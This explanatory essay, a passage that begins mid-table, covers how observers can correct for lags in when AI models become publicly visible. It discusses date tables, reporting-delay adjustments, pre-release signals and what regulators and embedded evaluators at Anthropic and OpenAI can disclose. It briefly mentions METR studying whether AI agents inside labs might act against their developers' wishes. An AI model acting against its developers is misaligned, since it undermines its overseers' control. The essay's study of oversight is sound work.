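| What can the leading labs do now? | Completion | None of the five |

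Derivative counts are useful in security, for example. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were based on Qwen models, so a flaw in a popular one could spread to many other models, whether or not Qwen is at the frontier.

Some organizations, such as a bank worried about AI-assisted hacking, need to know more than one date. Once a model's weights are released, any criminal with enough hardware can use it without filters. Some models are available through hosted access before then, so criminals who can get around the filters can use them sooner. The model is completed earlier still, and from then on a thief who stole the weights could use it too. Public indicators can help the bank with the dates of weight release and hosted access, but they give it almost no notice of completion.

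## How can outside observers correct for unequal lags?

Observers can remove part of the distortion by recording several dates for each model and adjusting recent counts separately for each type of developer. Neither step helps with models that their developers never mention. For those, observers depend on what regulators and evaluators inside the labs are allowed to tell them.

### Record several dates for each model

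Many databases give each model a single date. Here is a table of that kind, which uses the day the public could first use the model:

| Model | Date |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 |

R1 seems to be 86 days ahead of o3. The order looks less certain once each model has its own row of dates, with ranges where the exact date isn't public:

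| Model | Developer type | Completion | Internal deployment | Announcement | Hosted access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Western closed | Late January to late April 2024 | Unknown | 20 June 2024 | 20 June 2024 | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese open-weight | 1 November to 26 December 2024 | Unknown | 26 December 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 26 December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese open-weight | 1 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 | Unknown | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 |
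| o3 | Western closed | Start unknown, 16 April 2025 at the latest | Unknown | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | None |

OpenAI announced o3, with scores, 31 days before DeepSeek released R1, but made it available only after R1 was out. Which model comes first therefore depends on whether a chart uses announcement dates or access dates. Completion dates don't settle the order, because OpenAI may have kept training o3 after the announcement. For Sonnet and V3, using ranges instead of single dates changes the gap from 6.2 months to roughly 6 to 11.

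The latest possible completion date is the day outsiders first used the finished version. The earliest has to come from other facts, such as DeepSeek having built R1 on V3's base model, which means R1 can't be older than that model. If nothing limits one end of the range, the observer should leave it open, as with o3. The observer shouldn't enter the midpoint, because other people will soon copy it as a measurement.

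The observer should also record the date each entry was added to the table, because without it nobody can later work out how long models of a given type usually take to appear.

Charts should show Western closed, Chinese closed, Western open-weight, Chinese open-weight and academic models separately. A single line through all of them can rise or fall just because the mix of models has changed. Drawing each model's range of possible completion dates as a bar also helps, since overlapping bars show that the order of completion is unknown.

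### Adjust recent counts for reporting delay

Epidemiologists face right truncation too, because new cases of a disease take days to reach the official count. To correct for it, they check how many cases from earlier weeks had entered the count after the same delay, and then divide:

estimated total = cases seen so far ÷ share normally visible by now

Suppose an observer has seen 4 closed models finished three months ago, and 50% of closed models are normally visible after three months. The estimated total is 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8. If the observer has also seen 9 open-weight models of the same age, and 90% of open-weight models are normally visible by then, the estimated total is 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10, so the open-weight count needs only a small correction.

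With more invented figures, the same calculation changes the trend:

| Finished | Closed models seen | Share visible | Estimated total | Open models seen | Share visible | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ago | 9 | 90% | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Three months ago | 4 | 50% | 8 | 9 | 90% | 10 |
| One month ago | 1 | 10% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10 |

The raw figures suggest that closed labs have almost stopped finishing models, but the estimates are nearly flat.

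Using the same visible share for both groups would make this correction inaccurate. In the three-month row, 13 of an estimated 18 models are visible, or 72%. Dividing both counts by 72% gives 5.5 closed models and 12.5 open ones. The total is still 18, but the estimate has more than twice as many open models as closed ones, when the real ratio is 1.25. The total would also be wrong if the mix changed. If closed labs had finished 16 models instead of 8, the observer would see 17 models and estimate a total of 23.5, when the true number was 26.

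Small counts make the estimate seriously unreliable. If closed labs finished 8 models and each has a 50% chance of being visible, the observer will see between 2 and 6 of them about 93% of the time. Dividing by 50% could then easily give an estimate anywhere from 4 to 12. The problem is worse in the one-month row, where each of the 10 closed models has a 10% chance of being visible. There is a 35% chance that none is visible yet, which would make the estimate zero.

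The method also assumes that delays stay the same. If new safety reviews cut the visible share from 50% to 25%, the observer would see 2 of the 8 models, divide by the old share and estimate a total of 4. Closed labs would seem to have halved their output when they had only become slower to release it. The pauses and reviews of autumn 2026 could cause the same error in current data.

Models that stay internal permanently are missing from both the shares and the counts. If they make up one model in five, an estimate of 8 should be 10, but outsiders have no reliable way to learn that fraction.

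The biggest obstacle may be that AI developers rarely disclose when they finished a model, even after releasing it, whereas patients can usually say roughly when they fell ill. So the shares for closed labs would have to come from a handful of cases. This kind of correction is probably better for checking whether an apparent slowdown could be a reporting effect than for producing a figure to quote.

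It also estimates how many models are hidden, but not how good they are. To estimate the gap between closed and open developers, observers can subtract the open lag from the closed lag, add the result to the apparent gap, and carry the uncertainty through. With an apparent gap of 4 months, a closed lag of 1 to 5 months and an open lag of 0 to 2, the completion gap is between 3 and 9 months. That range is wide, but it reflects uncertainty that the single figure of 4 months leaves out.

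### Look for signs before release

Public code is a useful sign that an open-weight model is coming. Most people run downloaded weights with a shared library, such as vLLM or Hugging Face's Transformers, and a model with a new architecture won't work in the library until someone adds code for it. Developers often add this code before release so that people can run the model on the first day. Version 4.51.0 of Transformers, released on 5 April 2025, included support for Qwen3 just over three weeks before Alibaba posted the model's weights.

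Such code shows that a model is coming and how it is built, but not how well it performs. It also gives no warning of a model that reuses an existing architecture. Closed developers run their models on their own software, so they have no reason to add such code.

Closed labs sometimes test a model anonymously on a public site. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In early May 2024, a model labelled "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" appeared there and attracted a lot of attention. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May and confirmed that the chatbot had been a version of it. Visitors could therefore try the model about a week before its release, although testers chosen by OpenAI had received snapshots since early March.

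Unlike code, a test site gives some evidence of a model's ability. But observers can only guess who made the model until the developer confirms the name. A lab may also test several versions and release one or none.

Registries are much less reliable. OpenAI applied to register "GPT-5" as a US trademark on 18 July 2023, probably just to reserve the name, and didn't release the model until 7 August 2025, 751 days later. China requires public AI services to register, and this should happen closer to launch. Those registrations are therefore more useful for Chinese hosted products than for downloadable weights, but an app's entry may not reveal which model it runs.

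Developers usually publish system cards on release day, so the dates in them come too late to warn anyone. They still help correct the record for closed models, as with SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 three weeks before its release in April 2026. Evaluators' reports can also supply dates. As miclchen notes, METR received its first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and shared preliminary findings ten days later.

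All of this depends on the developer's cooperation, because an evaluator that never gets the model has no access date to publish. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 9 September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

### Who sees inside closed labs?

Regulators and a few outside researchers now receive information about models that the public can't use. What they may pass on varies a great deal:

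| Channel | Who sees the information | How soon | What the public may not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The summaries themselves |
| EU code of practice | The EU AI Office | Before the model goes on the market | The full model report |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's embedded team | During its work, with a public report afterwards | Any non-public information |
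| Apollo Research at OpenAI | A team of six | Over four months, with two public reports | Confidential evidence and unconfirmed statements by staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce's team and an OpenAI oversight committee | Over six weeks from early December 2026, with a public report afterwards | All results for internal-only models |

SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. With quarterly summaries, the office would learn of an assessment about six weeks after its completion on average, and after three months at worst.

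The office receives these summaries confidentially, so it could know about a dangerous unreleased model long before the public does. But it might not learn how old the model is, because the law requires a summary of the risk assessment rather than the date training ended.

Developers have to report critical safety incidents faster. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, gives the limit as 15 days from discovery, or less if someone faces an imminent risk of death or injury. The state may share these reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the public will get much less. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature describes an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027. An incident that the office reviews just after one report could take almost a year to appear in the next, and the developer would not be named.

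Developers must also publish documents about the frontier models they release. They can redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might follow both SB 53 and the EU code. The hypothetical company starts assessing risks when pretraining begins. It runs lighter tests each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) doubles, after each stage of post-training, and before more teams get access. It completes a full report before putting the model on the market, and it usually reassesses its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It publishes summaries "as necessary".

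A company that worked this way would have a dated series of capability measurements from the start of training to release. Outsiders could calculate the observability lag from just a few of those dates. But the example framework does not commit the company to publishing those dates, and a report due before market release may never be due for a model that stays internal.

### METR's work at Anthropic

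On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

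METR published its first assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates the underlying work from 12 August to 29 October. Readers therefore learned METR's findings 7 to 85 days after METR did, except for what Anthropic removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other AI developers move faster. In its October announcement, it gave compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly, and an outsider would need that information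 to date a model's completion.

A British parliamentary committee that asked about the redactions didn't get the unredacted report either. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to provide it and accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

The findings METR could publish still matter for any lag correction. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a three-month lag hides as much progress as a six-month lag did at the earlier rate. METR wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, which would make three months equivalent to between about four and nine months at the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated a speedup of 1.4 times, which makes three months equivalent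 to about four.

A second METR document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how late an outside judgement can arrive. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. This assessment became public 113 days after that date, which is a long delay for an early warning, especially if progress has doubled in speed.

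For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. METR was studying whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, and wasn't trying to rank the models. But a capability test on the same terms would be one of the most direct ways to correct for unequal lags, because outsiders could compare the companies' internal models at a single point in time, whatever their release schedules.

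### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower than METR's work at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

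Transluce will be able to study at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish the results, which go only to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn about that model's capabilities no sooner than if Transluce had never seen it. Transluce can say which access requests OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

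Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work across training, evaluations and internal deployment. Its terms on unreleased models look somewhat looser than Transluce's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

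METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using samples from relevant checkpoints. In principle, these could show when an ability first appeared. But METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and may have no reason to publish a timeline of capabilities. Goodfire, the remaining assessor, will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

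Even full employee access would leave gaps. Buck points out that AI companies keep some projects secret from their own staff, and guesses that working as a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Assessors with less access presumably close less of it.

### Are there similar channels for Chinese and academic developers?

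Chinese labs have paid for outside tests, such as Concordia AI's study of DeepSeek V4-Pro, but they have described no arrangement like METR's at Anthropic. The pre-launch tests of Tencent's Hy4 are closer to what Western evaluators did before 2026.

The Chinese government probably learns more. A company that needs a security assessment before launching a public service has to give officials information about it, so the state may know about a hosted model before its users do. Like California's confidential summaries, this information does little to help outside observers.

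SB 53 is unlikely to supply the missing information. As enacted, it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only those with annual revenue above $500 million must send summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about a tenth of that compute, as estimated from its published figures. The EU's rules reach further because they apply to companies that put powerful general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. But outsiders can already test models whose weights are posted, so the information missing from Chinese open-weight developers is mostly about the time before release and about models they keep closed.

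Academic groups usually fall far below these thresholds, and an embedded assessor would find little that an open project like Marin hasn't already made public. But when academics work with a company's unreleased model, the company's confidentiality terms determine what they can publish and when.
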